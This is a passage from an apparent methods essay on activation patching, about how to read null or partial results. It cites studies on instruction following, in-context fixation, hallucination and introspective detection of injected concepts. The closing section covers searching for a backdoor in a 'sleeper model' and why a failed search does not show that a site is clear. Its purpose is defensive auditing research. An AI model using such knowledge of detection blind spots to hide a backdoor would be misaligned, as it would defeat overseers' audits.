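If a patch had no effect on any question, its scores would all be close to zero. LLaMA-2's scores averaged about zero but had a standard deviation of almost 1, so many individual scores were far from zero in both directions. One possible reason is that the gap between the two runs was very small on some questions, a case that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) excludes when interpreting the score. Plotting each question's score against its gap would show whether this is the reason.

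A patch may also have real effects that cancel out when averaged across runs. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers told a model not to use a particular word, then patched in the residual stream at one position from a run without the instruction. Patching the last layer raised the word's probability by 0.38 in runs where the model had obeyed, while patching a slightly earlier layer lowered it by up to 0.15 in runs where the model had disobeyed. Averaging the two groups would have made the late layers look less important than they are. Investigators should therefore plot the distribution of scores and separate the runs by outcome.

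The same experiment shows how a null result can come from the choice of position. Patches in the first 18 layers changed the word's probability by less than 0.01, because later layers could still get the instruction from its original tokens. The next test would be to patch those tokens in the early layers.

### Several layers at once

Marín names three tests that could separate a distributed mechanism from one that single-layer patching missed: patching several consecutive layers together, intervening on specific subspaces of the residual stream, and resample ablation, which replaces activations with values from other inputs. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses the first, patching windows of two or four layers. It interprets a larger effect from a window as accumulated recovery, because the effect doesn't show that every layer in the window does the same job.

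Patching the residual stream over a window of layers at only the final token gives the same result as patching the window's last layer alone. The last patch overwrites whatever the earlier patches did at that position, and there are no later tokens to carry their effects. To test whether several layers contribute, the investigator can instead patch the outputs of those layers' attention modules or MLPs, or include more token positions.

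*In-Context Fixation* (2026) studies how Pythia-1B follows misleading labels in the examples it is given instead of the meaning of the question. The paper replaces the model's attention outputs with those from prompts with correct labels. Patching layer 7 alone recovered 47.8% of the gap, layer 11 recovered 42.4% and layer 10 recovered 25.9%, while no other layer reached 11%. A test that required a single layer to recover half the gap would have given a null result, but patching all three layers together recovered 98.4%.

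The three separate effects add up to 116%, more than the joint effect, so the layers partly duplicate one another. When the researchers patched individual heads instead, the top eight together recovered more than 100%, because they pushed the output beyond that of the control run. Scores above 1 can occur without a fault in the code, although Marín treats them as impossible.

### A state that returns after the patch

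Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. A patch at one step may therefore remove an anomalous state that the model then rebuilds from the words it has already written. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, studied this in Qwen2.5-1.5B with prompts that gave both true and false answers when sampled repeatedly. For example, the model sometimes named Naypyidaw as the capital of Myanmar and sometimes Yangon. Akarlar swapped activations between true and false runs of the same prompt, one layer at a time, after the model had produced its first token.

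At the most effective layer, an inducing patch produced a false answer in 87.5% of 24 trials. The most effective restoring patch produced a true answer in 33.3%, compared with 12.5% for a patch from a true run on a different prompt. Akarlar concludes that false answers are like a basin that is easy to fall into and hard to leave.

The model's usual error rate could explain much of this asymmetry. When Akarlar resampled the prompts without a patch, only 10.4% of the answers were correct, so any disturbance that made the model start afresh might produce many false answers. Akarlar ran control patches only for restoring true answers, so we don't know how often an irrelevant patch would have corrupted a true run.

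The asymmetry also doesn't locate the false answers in any layer. Across the 28 layers, the success rate averaged 68.5% for inducing patches and 16.0% for restoring patches, with standard deviations of 9.1 and 6.5 percentage points. With 24 trials per layer, chance alone would produce standard deviations of up to about 9.5 and 7.5 points if all layers were equally effective. The peaks at layers 20 and 24 may therefore be noise. Even a reliable asymmetry would be compatible with a single location, because interactions with the rest of the network can make inducing and restoring patches succeed at different rates.

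Patching for longer seemed to help. At layer 20, restoring patches corrected 12.5% of the false answers when they covered one step and 33.3% when they covered four. But those rates come from three and eight corrected trials, and elsewhere in the paper Akarlar reports rates of 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3% for the same one-step patch. The longer patches may also have determined the first few words of the right answer. Supplying those words as text, without a patch, would show how much of the improvement they explain.

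Akarlar also removed a single direction that separated true from false runs with about 80% accuracy. The model kept giving false answers, and the signal returned within two or three steps. Akarlar takes this as evidence that the boundary between the two states is not linear. But the model may not have used that direction even though a probe could read it, as with the probe subspaces in the bracket networks, or the signal may have occupied several dimensions. *Refit the Probe* argues that ablating one direction is not a test of necessity. An investigator can fit a new probe after the ablation. If the new probe still separates the runs, the investigator should ablate a higher-rank subspace before trying non-linear methods.

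### One layer that stands out

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a clearer partial result. The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B at layer 37 of 62, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model answered yes in 39.0% of trials with an added vector and in none of the trials without one.

They then replaced the output of each later component with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing any one attention layer's output had little effect. Replacing the output of the MLP at layer 45 reduced the detection rate to 24.2%, the largest drop. This MLP was also the only component whose output significantly raised the detection rate when they copied it into a run without an injection. The detection rate without an injection is zero, so replacing the MLP's output closed only 38% of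 the gap, and the model must have other ways to detect the injection.

This result locates part of the behaviour in a component, not a subspace, because the patch replaced the MLP's whole output. The researchers also searched for smaller units and found features in layers 45 to 61 that favour the answer "No". Injections suppress these features, and returning up to 200 of them to their normal values reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Restoring 200 features that favour "Yes" had almost no effect, so the number of features restored can't explain the drop. Hundreds of thousands of earlier features help suppress the "No" features, and no small group of them had a large effect.

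A single direction only partly explained which concepts the model detected. The researchers split each concept's vector into a part along the direction that separated detected from undetected concepts on average, and a remainder. Replacing the first part with that of an undetected concept lowered the detection rate from 66.1% to 39.0%, and replacing the remainder lowered it to 44.4%.

In another test, they subtracted one vector from the other in pairs of detected concepts, then injected both the difference and its negative. For 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported an injected thought in both cases. A threshold along a single direction can't produce this result, because reversing the vector also reverses its value along that direction. But a detector that responds to the length of the activation within a plane could produce it, and a rank-2 patch might still capture the signal. The result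 is therefore evidence against a single direction, but not against a low-rank subspace.

No component had a meaningful effect in the base model, which the researchers see as a sign that the mechanism develops in later training. But the base model claimed to detect an injected thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Since there was no difference in detection rate for a patch to reduce, this null result is weak evidence that the mechanism was absent. Better evidence is that the most important "No" feature responded much more weakly to injections in the base model.

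### Wording a negative result

If patches at one site fail on the sleeper model, an investigator could write, "On 100 new prompts, restoring patches of rank 1 to 8 at the last prompt token after layer 14 closed 3% of the gap on average (95% confidence interval −2% to 8%)." Writing "the backdoor is not in layer 14" would claim too much. The report should also give the method used to estimate the subspaces, the number of triggers tested, and the score of a whole-activation patch at the same site.

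The confidence interval shows how large an effect the experiment could have missed. If none of 24 patched runs changes its answer, the true success rate could still be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence. Finding no effect in these runs would therefore not show that there is none.

A series of failed single-layer patches doesn't establish that a mechanism is distributed. The investigator would also need to show that patching several sites together works when patching each one alone does not. Marín limits the null result to single-layer patches in two models and leaves open whether the mechanism is distributed or the method missed it. Similarly, the Gemma experiments support the claim that no single attention layer had a large effect, but not the claim that attention plays no part. The researchers think that attention layers contribute collectively.

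A report of a null or partial result should also say which intervention was used, because ablation can fail where patching succeeds, as Khemais proved. If removing a subspace has no effect, the model doesn't need it at that site on the tested prompts, but may still use it when it is present.

A null result is more informative if the investigator has run the same search on a model with a backdoor in a known place. If the search finds that backdoor, the report can give the backdoor's strength and rank as an example of what the method can detect. If the search misses it, a null result in the suspect model is not evidence that the site is clear.
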